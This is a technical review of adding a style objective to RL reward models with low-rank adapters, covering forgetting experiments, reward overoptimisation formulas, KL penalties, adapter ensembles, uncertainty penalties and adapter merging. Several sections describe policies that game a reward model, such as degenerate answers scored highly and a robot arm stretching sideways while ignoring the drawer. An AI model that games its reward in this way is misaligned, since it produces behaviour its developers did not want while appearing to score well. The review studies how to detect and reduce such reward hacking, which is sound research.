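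Every version should train on the same 200 pairs. In Marta and colleagues' procedure, the clips come from the policy still in training, so the methods learned from different pairs. A reward model that deteriorates early produces a worse policy, whose clips are then less useful. Training the reward model on a fixed set of clips removes this difference and doesn't require a policy.

Five versions would separate the explanations:

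| Hidden layers | Output layer |
|---|---|
| All weights trained | Trained |
| All weights trained | Frozen |
| Rank-16 adapter | Trained |
| Rank-16 adapter | Frozen |
| Rank-256 adapter | Frozen |

The rank-256 adapter can make any change to a 256×256 layer, but like the rank-16 adapter, it trains two matrices whose product is added to the frozen weights. Comparing the two therefore tests the effect of the rank limit while keeping the rest of the method the same.

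With six learning rates and 15 runs for each, the experiment needs 450 short training runs. The researchers would save each model at regular intervals and select the first copy that ranks, say, 85% of held-out new pairs correctly. They would then measure that copy's accuracy on held-out old pairs and check that the selected copies have a similar average loss on the new pairs.

The saved copies could also show whether old accuracy depends only on how far a model's predictions have moved. If it does, all five versions should fall on one curve when old accuracy is plotted against that distance. If the rank-16 adapters lie above the curve, the low rank itself probably gives some protection.

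The researchers should run each experiment twice, once with labels based on the new style alone and once with labels based on the sum of the old and new rewards, because labels based on the sum could make even full fine-tuning appear to preserve the original reward. The same design works for a language reward model, although each run takes more compute.

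## What happens when a policy is trained against the adapted reward

A reward model can do well on held-out preference pairs and still mislead the policy that trains on it, because the pairs contain behaviours already recorded, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. After long training against a reward model, a language model was asked to name a company that gives back to the community. Its answer degenerated into phrases like "quality and quality and ensure quality". The reward model scored the answer 7.1, while the gold reward model, which stands in for true quality, scored it −0.9.

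### How the policy finds the errors

When a policy starts out behaving much like the clips or texts people compared, the reward model's errors are mostly small. Some behaviours score slightly too high and others slightly too low. Training makes high-scoring behaviours more common even when the scores are wrong, so the overrated ones spread and the underrated ones disappear. The policy then tries variations on its current behaviour, and training again favours the overrated ones. Eventually the policy behaves in ways that nobody has compared, where the reward model's errors can be much larger.

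In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured the reward model's accuracy while training policies to summarise Reddit posts. As an ordinarily trained policy moved away from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's summaries dropped towards 50%, which is no better than guessing.

A policy can favour overrated behaviour and still improve in true quality. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width, half of every gain in score is real. For true quality to fall, the errors in the score have to get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues think this caused most of the decline in their experiments. In their example, a reward model trained on comparisons in which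 the longer answer was always better may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to this rise and fall. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, but a larger n puts more pressure on the reward model. Here the KL divergence measures how far the selected answers differ from the policy's usual ones, and the average is over the selected answers:

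KL = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, they calculate it as log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold reward, measured from the original policy's average, is

R = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α determines how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly the errors pull it down. This α is unrelated to the α in the adapter weight α/r. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5:

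| Answers per prompt (n) | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

At these values, the gold reward would return to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

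Reinforcement learning can take a policy much further from its starting point. The fitted curve for reinforcement learning is d(α − β log d), with its own values of α and β, and it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). In these experiments, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. In one of Ono and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell.

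More preference data reduced the problem, but α and β didn't vary regularly with the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for this relationship. A developer with 200 new pairs therefore can't use these results to calculate how long a policy can safely train.

### Why a style objective is exposed

A few hundred pairs cover few behaviours, and a policy can often exaggerate a style more easily than it can do a task well. In the made-up drawer example, the adapted score was 3p + 2s, where p is the drawer's progress. Now s is the arm's distance to the right of the middle, in units of 10 centimetres. In the labelled clips, s lay between 0 and 1. The owner doesn't care about distance beyond 1, so the true reward is 3p + 2 × min(s, 1), but the reward model keeps adding 2 for each extra unit of s.

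| | Adapted score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer closed, arm 10 cm to the right | 5 | 5 |
| Drawer open, arm 30 cm to the right | 6 | 2 |

The policy scores highest by stretching to the right and ignoring the drawer. This can happen even if the reward model ranks every labelled pair correctly. The original objective is intact, since closing the drawer still earns 3 points, but the style earns more. Halving the adapter weight would lower the scores to 4 for closing the drawer and 3 for stretching. That fixes this case, but an arm that could reach 50 centimetres to the right would then score 5 with the drawer open.

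The style reward that Marta and colleagues used for the arm also levels off, but the height reward for their walking and running robots has no upper limit, so the objective favors exaggerating the style. Even so, they report that in Walker the fully fine-tuned reward model overfitted to the style, and the robot's walking suffered so much that jumping higher also became harder.

A preference for short answers has the same weakness. If all the labelled answers had between 100 and 300 words, the reward model has no training data on five-word answers, and a policy can shorten an answer much more easily than it can correct one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied policies trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Smaller policies, and policies kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features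 such as length. Correcting for length in the objective did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. These results are about the policy's capacity, so they don't show whether a low-rank adapter makes a reward model more prone to the same error.

### New labels during policy training

Collecting new pairs while the policy trains, as Marta and colleagues do, can correct such errors once the policy starts to exploit them. Suppose a new pair in the drawer example compares the arm stretched to the right with the arm that closed the drawer. The reward model gives the stretched arm a 73% chance of winning. A judge who considers both task and style would prefer the closed drawer 95% of the time, and each such label would correct the model strongly. A judge who considers only style would see no difference, so its labels would lower the stretched arm's score but give no more credit for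 closing the drawer.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning on language models. If developers split a run that covers a distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold reward increases by

βd log k.

With β = 0.2, d = 10 and k = 4, the increase is about 2.8. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed. It can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Adding ten labels for an adapter is also a much smaller change than training a new reward model, so the formula only suggests that fresh labels help.

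Labels help only while someone is still providing them. The 200 labels that Marta and colleagues collected for the real drawer ran out after about a fifth of the policy's training, as Spot's did, so nobody could correct errors that the policy found later. Collecting ten labels every 50,000 steps, instead of every 10,000, would have spread the same 200 labels over the whole run, but the reward model would have learned the style later.

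### What the robot experiments can show

Marta and colleagues discuss overoptimisation alongside overfitting but didn't measure it separately. Any harm from overoptimisation would lower the policies' true returns, so the adapter's higher original returns are encouraging. But a policy can also earn a low return because its reward model was already damaged, as seems to have happened with full fine-tuning in Drawer-Close.

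Separating the two causes would require plotting the reward model's score next to the true return during training. The reported curves show the true returns and success rates but not the score.

No published gold-reward curve seems to compare an adapter with full fine-tuning of the same reward model, with all else equal. Results from language models do show that training only an adapter isn't enough to prevent overoptimisation. Yang and colleagues used a low-rank adapter to turn a 70-million-parameter language model into a reward model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the reward model's score kept rising while the gold reward started to fall at large n. Their frozen network was a plain language model, though, and adapting a network that is already a good reward model might lead to less overoptimisation.

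### Keeping the policy close to where it started

The usual protection in language models is a KL penalty, which subtracts

c × log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

from the reward for answer y, with c as the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping early. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, although they warn that this may be sensitive to the training settings.

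Zhai and colleagues point out that the penalty can be weak for bad answers. If the policy has become half as likely to write a certain answer, the logarithm is −0.69, and the penalty becomes a small bonus. The average penalty over all the policy's answers is never negative, but a single bad answer that the reward model overrates can also get a bonus. They instead use the square of the logarithm, which is never negative.

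A KL penalty makes sense only if the starting policy is worth staying close to. In Marta and colleagues' experiments, the policies started from scratch, so a penalty would have kept the robot close to random movements. A developer who starts from a policy that already closes the drawer could use that policy as the reference. This would discourage the robot from neglecting the drawer, but it would also slow the change in style.

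### Ensembles of adapters

Another approach is to lower the reward for behaviours that the reward model is unsure about. An ensemble of several reward models can estimate this uncertainty because its members tend to disagree about unfamiliar behaviour. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with five fully fine-tuned language reward models that differed only in the starting values of the reward head and the order of the training data.

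How the developers combine the ensemble members' scores can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose four members give answer X a score of 4 and one gives it 9, while all five give answer Y 4.5. X ranks higher if the developers average the scores, but Y ranks higher if they take the minimum.

| Combined score | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 4.5 |
| Lowest score | 4 | 4.5 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 3 | 4.5 |

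When the ensemble's scores are averaged, one member that overrates X is enough to make X win. In best-of-n sampling with 25% of the labels wrong, Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation when they used the mean, but not when they used the lowest score or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, those two methods only reduced overoptimisation, but adding a KL penalty with a strength of 0.01 removed the rest with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a strength of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance.

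Zhai and colleagues replaced the full models with adapters in UP-RLHF, a method from December 2023 whose name stands for uncertainty-penalized reinforcement learning from human feedback. Five adapters share one frozen language model, which makes the ensemble much cheaper. They tested it on two tasks:

| | Summaries of Reddit posts | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | OPT-1.3B | Llama-2-7B |
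| Reward model | OPT-350M | Llama-2-7B |
| Gold reward model | GPT-J-6B, fine-tuned | SteamSHP-XL, 3B |
| Source of the labels | Gold reward model | People |

The summary task is the cleaner test because the gold model also labelled the training pairs. For answers, the gold model is smaller than the reward model it is used to check. Zhai and colleagues chose it because it was trained on more data, but some of the difference between the two models' scores may just reflect different estimates of what people like.

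An ordinary ensemble of adapters estimated uncertainty poorly. Disagreement among its members rose quickly as the policy's KL divergence went from 0 to 50, which made it hard to tell good summaries from the overoptimised ones that appeared between about 50 and 100. Zhai and colleagues suspect that the members were nearly identical, since each learns only an update to the same frozen weights.

They therefore added a term to the training objective that pushes the adapters apart. It stacks the A matrices of all five adapters into one tall matrix and rewards a high value of

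nuclear norm / Frobenius norm.

The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and dividing by the Frobenius norm keeps training from raising the ratio just by making the weights larger. If each A is a single row of length 1, five identical rows give a ratio of 1 and five perpendicular rows give √5 (about 2.24). Different A matrices allow the members to disagree but don't force them to, because the scores also depend on B. In the experiment, the term did help, and with it disagreement rose gradually as the policy moved away.

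The policy's reward is the mean score minus

β₂(u − ū),

where u is the standard deviation of the five scores, ū is its average over all the earlier answers and β₂ is the strength of the penalty. An answer with more disagreement than usual loses reward, and one with less gains some. For the scores in the example, with β₂ = 1 and ū = 0.5, X would get 3.5 and Y would get 5.

On summaries, averaged over four runs, training against the mean of the diverse ensemble still led to significant overoptimisation. With the penalty, it disappeared. The gold reward was higher even though the reward model's own score was lower, as we would expect if the policy had stopped exploiting errors. The comparison is convincing for this task because both policies used the same kind of ensemble.

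On both tasks, UP-RLHF also achieved a much higher gold reward than ordinary training with a fully fine-tuned reward model. This is the closest published result to a comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning, but UP-RLHF used an ensemble of five adapters and an uncertainty penalty. The penalty probably accounts for much of the improvement, since training against the adapters' mean reward alone led to overoptimisation.

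An ensemble would only partly protect an adapted reward model. If every adapter uses the same frozen reward model, all the members inherit its errors and may agree on them, so penalizing disagreement would mainly catch errors in scoring the new style.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) came closer to this arrangement in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*. They found that adapters on a plain language model did not predict rewards well, so they first fine-tuned the whole model on one set of preferences and then trained three adapters, each with its own reward head, on another. With best-of-n sampling, this ensemble did about as well as three separate reward models when GPT-4 compared the answers with a baseline. In reinforcement learning, it had the best win rates of the methods they could run. They did not measure how well the adapted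 models kept the first set of preferences.

Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean made little difference in their tests, which seems to contradict Zhai and colleagues. But the best-of-n experiments stopped at 200 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of only 4.3, so there may have been little overoptimisation for the penalty to prevent.

### Uncertainty from a single adapter

Yang and colleagues estimate uncertainty from one adapter. They train it as usual and then ask how much its weights could change before they fitted the preference pairs noticeably worse. The method, called Laplace-LoRA, treats the trained weights as the centre of a bell curve. The curve is narrow where the data determine the weights closely and wide where they don't. The variance of a score is then

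Λ = gᵀΣg,

where g contains the slopes of the score with respect to the adapter's weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the bell curve.

An adapter might have one weight for the side the arm works from and one for the height of its gripper. In 200 pairs, the clips differ by one unit in side and not at all in gripper height, and the model gives the preferred side an 88% chance. The pairs contribute a curvature of 200 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 21, for the side weight. If both weights start with a variance of 1, the standard deviation of the side weight falls to about 0.21, while that of the height weight stays at 1. The change in score from raising the gripper by one unit is therefore almost five times as uncertain as the change from moving one unit to the side.

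Yang and colleagues subtract a multiple of either √Λ or Λ from the score. In best-of-n sampling, both penalties gave considerably better gold rewards than the unpenalised adapter, and Λ was perhaps slightly better than √Λ. Like an ensemble of adapters, the method treats the frozen weights as certain, so it would miss errors in the original reward model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) estimates a distribution over rewards from a few example comparisons supplied when the model is used.

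### A method that leaves the reward model alone

Ono and colleagues change only the training of the policy. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers, and an answer's advantage A is its score minus the group's average. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates the smallest change to the reward head that would flip the sign:

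Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the reward model's internal representation of the answer and h̄ is the group's average. It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the error to guard against. With ε = 0.1 and a distance of 2 between h and h̄, an advantage of 0.5 keeps 60% of its effect. An advantage of 0.1 gets a factor of −1, so the update reverses.

The method was compared with others by the percentage of answers that a gold model preferred to human-written ones. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained, and AdvPO trains the policy against a pessimistic estimate of the reward.

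| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on both summary tasks, so the good results from Coste and colleagues and from Zhai and colleagues don't hold in every setting. Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models for the ensemble to keep the total size comparable, but larger ones didn't help with Pythia 1B. They also used the gold model's evaluations to choose every method's settings, which a developer with only human preferences couldn't do. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, and at a strength of 0.001 its gold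 reward collapsed too.

SignCert-PO needs neither the old preference data nor extra reward models, so it would suit a developer who has only a finished reward model and a new adapter. It helped most when the reward model had been trained on the least data. But even the smallest training set had 116,000 preference pairs, hundreds of times more than an owner would provide. Ono and colleagues also trained all the reward model's weights rather than an adapter.

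## When the old and new objectives conflict, and when there are several adapters

Two objectives conflict when no behaviour excels at both, and then even a perfect reward model can't produce a policy that does. For example, when something blocks the right side of the drawer, the robot can close it from the left or stay on the right, but it can't do both. Interference is a fault in the reward model, where training for one objective changes how the model scores the other. An adapter interferes with the old objective if it learns to reward staying on the right but also stops rewarding progress in closing the drawer, even when the right side is clear and the robot could satisfy both objectives.

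When the objectives conflict, developers have to decide how much of one to give up. Better labels or different training settings can reduce interference. Developers who mistake interference for a conflict accept a loss they could have avoided.

### Telling a conflict from interference

Testing for conflict requires examining behaviour rather than the reward model. In a simulator with two known reward functions, researchers can train one policy on each function and others on weighted sums of the two. If one of the mixed policies does about as well on each objective as the policy trained for that objective alone, the objectives don't conflict. If none does, the best policies form a Pareto front, which *MapReduce LoRA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the solutions that can't improve on one objective without getting worse on another.

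Marta and colleagues report no such policies, but their results for Drawer-Close strongly suggest that the two objectives barely conflict there. When they combined the adapter with SURF and used 400 new pairs, the arm earned 4691 on the original task, more than with any other method, and its style penalty was only 0.48. The arm can evidently close the drawer while staying almost entirely on the right. A conflict between the objectives therefore can't explain why full fine-tuning earned only 3412 on the original task with the same number of pairs.

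Interference shows up in pairs that differ on the old objective and match on the new one. In the made-up drawer example, the adapted reward should be 3p + 2s, where p is the drawer's progress toward closing and s is whether it is approached from the right. Suppose training produces p + 2s instead. For a closed and an open drawer, both approached from the left, the old model gives the closed one a 95% chance of being preferred, and the adapted model gives it 73%. The adapted model still ranks the pair correctly, so the interference is visible only in the drop from 95% to 73%.

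*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* gives an example from language models, where training for harmlessness cut the helpfulness margin by 69%. The two datasets shared less than 1% of their prompts, and no pair appeared in both with opposite labels, so one policy could in principle have learned both sets of preferences. The harmlessness updates were also nearly perpendicular to the helpfulness updates, so the second stage of training didn't directly oppose the first.

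On another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, training for helpfulness after harmlessness raised the harmlessness margin from 14.1 to 16.9. Two objectives with the same names can interfere in one dataset and support each other in another. These experiments trained policies and carried one adapter from each stage to the next, so they don't show how often a new adapter on a frozen reward model would interfere.

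### The adapter weight in Cheetah

Marta and colleagues tested adapter weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 in their Cheetah trial. At higher weights, the agent did better on the style objective (holding the head high) but earned a lower return on the original objective (running fast). They conclude that developers can control the balance by adjusting a single number.

However, they set the weight during training, which isn't the same as training one adapter and lowering its weight afterwards. Suppose an adapter has a single trainable number b and adds w × b × s to the score, where w is the adapter weight. The adapter fits the labels best when it adds 2s. The table shows how much extra score the arm gets for working from the right.

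| Adapter weight w | Set before training, which runs until the labels fit | Set before training, which stops at b = 1 | Changed after training at w = 1 until the labels fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If training runs long enough, b grows to 4 or 8 and cancels out the smaller weight. The weight matters during training only because training stops early, as it probably did in Cheetah, where the adapter received just a few hundred updates.

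With the Adam optimiser, training an adapter at weight w is equivalent to training it at a weight of 1 with the learning rate for B multiplied by w. For example, a weight of 0.25 is equivalent to a quarter of the learning rate for B. This is because the update wBA equals B′A, with B′ = wB, and the size of Adam's steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so B′ moves at w times the learning rate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, prove that the equivalence is exact for adapters that start with B at zero, provided that Adam runs without weight decay, clipping or its small constant ε.

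The Cheetah trial therefore compared slow with fast learning, apart from the run at weight 0, where the adapter can't learn. Slower learning can reduce interference, so a smaller emphasis on style may not be the only reason for the higher original return at low weights. Each run also collected labels on clips from its own policy, so the adapters learned from different data.

The trade-off in this trial may not be a Pareto front either. With 50 new pairs in Cheetah, the adapter combined with SURF earned 546 on the original task and −19 on style, while the adapter alone earned 450 and −41. A policy could do better on both objectives, so at least some of the adapter's shortfall didn't come from a conflict between them.

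A developer who wants to choose the balance later can train the adapter once at a weight of 1 and then lower the weight. Lowering it leaves A and B unchanged and needs no new labels, but each weight still requires training a new policy.

### Why the weight isn't an exchange rate

In the one-layer drawer example, halving the adapter weight halves the value of working from the right. A reward model with several layers doesn't behave so simply, because an adapter in one layer changes the input to the adapters in later layers. Take two layers with a single weight of 1 each, and let each adapter add w to its layer's weight. For an input of 1, the score is

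(1 + w)(1 + w).

The score is 1 at w = 0, 2.25 at w = 0.5 and 4 at w = 1, so half the adapter weight produces 42% of the full change. Non-linear functions between the layers add thresholds, so the adapter may not affect some behaviours until its weight passes a certain value.

Lowering the adapter's weight weakens everything it learned, including its response to wrong labels and any interference with the old objective. This may reduce the interference, but it also weakens some of the style.

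A single score also doesn't show how much each objective contributed. With an adapted reward of 3p + 2s, a drawer fully closed from the left scores 3, and so does a drawer one-third closed from the right. A developer who sees only the total can't require a minimum level of progress or tell which objective the policy is sacrificing. Switching the adapter off recovers the old score, and subtracting this from the total gives the adapter's contribution. But that contribution includes both the style reward and any interference with the old objective. In the example where training produced p + 2s, the contribution is 2s − 2p, and the −2p is interference.

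Separate scores would also let developers adjust the scale of each objective, which can matter as much as the nominal weights. De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, trained a language model to write text that was both negative and informal. Two classifiers scored the styles, and the researchers combined their outputs in several ways:

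| How the classifiers' outputs entered the reward | Texts with both styles |
|---|---|
| Probabilities after calibration | 19.0% |
| Probabilities | 38.5% |
| Raw scores | 52.7% |
| +1 or −1 for each style | 56.8% |
| Weights that varied with each classifier's gradient | 60.3% |

The first four versions weighted both styles equally, yet the share of texts with both styles ranged from 19% to 57%. The same classifiers also judged the finished texts, so the percentages may overstate how well the model learned the styles. Still, the wide range suggests that equal weights don't ensure equal influence on the policy. An adapted reward model has no separate style score for developers to rescale.

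### Two adapters on one reward model

The owner may later want the drawer closed slowly as well as from the right. The developers could train a second adapter for speed and add both to the frozen layer:

h = W₀x + w₁B₁A₁x + w₂B₂A₂x.

Within this layer, the two contributions add up. The next step is usually a non-linear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose that for some state of the robot, a ReLU unit's input is −1 without the adapters, and each adapter adds 0.8.

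| Active adapters | Input to the unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| Right-hand side only | −0.2 | 0 |
| Slow closing only | −0.2 | 0 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The unit's output changes only when both adapters are applied. If the reward head multiplies this output by −5, the score falls by 3, which is as much as closing the drawer is worth in the drawer example. Testing each adapter separately in this state would not reveal the problem.

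Halving both adapter weights would bring the unit's input back to −0.2 and its output to zero. That would solve the problem in this unit but weaken both styles. Developers therefore have to test the exact combination and weights they intend to use. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of adapters grows, since five adapters can form 26 combinations of two or more.

Marta and colleagues leave the use of several adapters to future work. They warn that the stakes are higher in robotics than in text or image generation, because a robot that neglects its original task may behave unsafely and have to stop.

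### Keeping the updates apart

A common proposal is to make the adapters' updates orthogonal, meaning that the entry-by-entry products of any two update matrices sum to zero. *LoRI* (2025) describes adapters that are approximately orthogonal with high probability, and reports that the remaining interference after merging is typically minor.

But orthogonality doesn't prevent the problem in the ReLU example. Suppose the unit has a bias of −1 and two inputs, both equal to 1, and the adapters' updates are [0.8 0] and [0 0.8]. The updates are orthogonal because each adapter changes the weight on a different input. The unit still adds their effects before applying ReLU, so together they raise its output to 0.6.

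*Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) reports a similar gap in practice, where even strictly orthogonal adapters did not keep their meanings separate after merging. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, combined adapters for different subjects in language models and found that the angle between two updates poorly predicted how well the combination worked. This second result is weak evidence because the models scored only about 0.5% and 1.2% on the main test of combinations, which is too low to show much difference between methods.

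The nearly orthogonal updates in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* also did not prevent a large loss of helpfulness. Orthogonal updates may still help when adapters would otherwise push the same weights in opposite directions. A related way to protect an old objective is to project the gradients during training, as in *HPSv3++*.

### Merging adapters into one

Developers can also merge several adapters into a single one, and the result depends on exactly what they average. Averaging the updates gives

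½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂).

Averaging the factors first and then multiplying them gives

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

Each adapter's own update now has a weight of a quarter instead of a half. The last two terms belong to neither adapter. B₁A₂, for example, takes the features that the second adapter reads and writes them in the first adapter's output directions. The two kinds of average are equal when the adapters have the same A or the same B, but not in general.

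Factor averaging can also fail because different pairs of factors can produce the same update. Li and colleagues describe many such pairs, since (BG⁻¹)(GA) = BA for any invertible matrix G. In the drawer example, the adapter that adds 2s could have A = [0 1] and B = [2], or A = [0 −1] and B = [−2]. A developer who averages the factors of these two equivalent adapters gets A = [0 0] and B = [0], and the preference for the right-hand side disappears. Averaging the updates would leave the preference unchanged.

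This sign reversal is an extreme case, but *TwistedMerge* (2026) reports the same dependence in trained rank-4 adapters for image features. Rewriting the factors in an equivalent form changed the result of averaging them, while a method based on the full updates stayed stable. The experiment tested only this stability, not whether the stable method was more accurate.

Factor averaging is still used, for example as the default in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on merging language models to suit individual users. An exact alternative is to stack the A matrices on top of each other and place the weighted B matrices side by side. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) averages two rank-64 adapters this way into one of rank 128, with α doubled to keep the adapter weight the same. For the drawer's reward model, two rank-16 adapters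 would become one of rank 32. Stacking removes the cross terms, but an average still gives each adapter only half its weight. In the ReLU example, this keeps the unit's output at zero but weakens both styles. Stacking the two adapters at full weight would raise the output to 0.6 again.

### Merging compared with training together

Even an exact average of the updates can differ from what training on both objectives would produce. Suppose a model has one weight θ. The loss for the first objective is ½θ², which is lowest at 0, and the loss for the second is 1.5(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Training separately and then averaging gives θ = 0.5. Training on the sum of the losses gives θ = 0.75, because the second loss rises three times as much as the first for the same distance from its minimum.

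Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, prove a general version of this result for bowl-shaped losses. Averaging and joint training give the same result when both losses curve equally in every direction. They also ran what may be the closest published test of merged adapters on a model that judges text. For each of six criteria, they trained one adapter on Qwen3-8B to judge single answers and another to choose between two answers. They then merged the two adapters, separately trained a new one on both kinds of data, and tested all the adapters on single answers. The scores are macro-F₁, which weights performance equally between answers that meet the criterion and answers that don't.

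| Criterion | Single-answer adapter | Merged adapters | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds like AI | 71.0 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| Criminality | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| Safety leakage | 88.6 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Hallucination | 94.9 | 90.9 | 99.6 |
| Tool parameters | 88.8 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Correctness | 94.5 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Average | 87.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

In Zangooei and colleagues' test, the merged judge did worse than the single-answer adapter on four of the six criteria, even with the best merge weight for each. But both adapters in a pair taught the same criterion in different formats, so the test doesn't cover two competing objectives. The judge also writes a reason and a verdict instead of giving a numerical reward. The result may depend on the data, since an earlier judge called Prometheus 2 did better with merging than with joint training. Zangooei and colleagues attribute this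 to Prometheus 2's two datasets having separate origins, which lets averaging cancel out some of the errors.

*DogeRM* (2024) merges a reward model based on Llama 2 with language models specialised in mathematics or code, and reports that this can improve the reward model's performance in those areas. However, it combines subject knowledge with an existing reward rather than combining two adapters trained for different preferences.

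Chen and colleagues merged adapters repeatedly in models that generate images, video and text. In each round, they trained one adapter per reward, averaged the adapters and folded the average into the base model. In the one-weight example, this brings the model closer to the joint optimum than a single merge does. With a limit on each round's training like the one in their proof (η = 1/3), θ settles at 0.67. Shorter rounds bring it closer to 0.75. Their claim that the process converges on the joint optimum is therefore too strong in general, though it may be a good approximation when each round is short.

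On the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, four rounds improved the match between text and image by 36.1%, human preference by 4.6% and the rendering of text by 55.7%. A model trained only for human preference improved that score by 7.2%, so the merged model fell short of a specialist. Merging reward models is riskier, because a policy trained on the merged scores learns to exploit their errors.

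Changing the merge weights doesn't necessarily remove interference. In *ACLArena* (2026), which merges language models trained for different tasks, giving one model more weight usually improved performance on its own task and worsened it on others. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) warns that simply mixing single-objective adapters may miss the best compromises, especially when their weights are nearly equal.

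Training the adapters together lets them adjust to each other. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) gives a language model one adapter per objective and trains them all under varying mixtures of weights, so the training includes the combinations that users will later request. The method adapts policies, but the same idea could work for a reward model. In the drawer example, developers would train the adapters for side and speed on pairs that vary in both, with labels that also account for closing the drawer. To add another objective later, they would have to retrain the existing adapters or accept an untested combination.

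## Other ways to add an objective and keep the old one

An adapter works inside the old reward model, so developers get one blended score and can't cleanly separate the two objectives. They can avoid this by leaving the old model unchanged and adding a second score to its output. Other methods still change the old model but use old data, an extra loss or a restricted update to limit forgetting. These alternatives differ a lot in what they require, and only a few guarantee anything about the old reward.

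### A separate style reward

The simplest arrangement is to train a second reward model on the style and add its score with a weight w:

total = old reward + w × style reward.

In the drawer example, this gives 3p + 2ws, where p is the drawer's progress and s is 1 for working from the right. The developers need only the old model's scores, not its weights or training data. The old term, 3p, stays exactly the same whatever the style model learns. Doubling w doubles the reward for working from the right for every behaviour, which isn't true of an adapter weight in a network with several layers. The total can still rank behaviours differently from the old reward, just as an adapted score can.

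A separate style model also needs different labels than an adapter does. It should learn from judgements of style alone, which would push an adapter to erase the old reward. If people judge the whole behaviour instead, the second model learns 3p + 2s, and adding it to the old reward at a weight of 1 gives 6p + 2s, which counts the drawer's progress twice.

Adding scores isn't always the right way to combine them. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot that added a speed term with a weight of 1 to two posture terms with weights of 0.5 each. A robot that stands still at the right height therefore gets half the maximum reward. The benchmark's own reward multiplies posture by a speed factor, so the same robot gets only a sixth of the maximum.

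The drawer's owner could use p(3 + 2s) in the same way. A drawer closed from the left would score 3, a drawer half closed from the right would score 2.5, and a drawer left open would score 0 from either side. But multiplication needs a meaningful zero, which a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't have. Adding 100 to all its scores would leave its predictions unchanged but greatly change the product.

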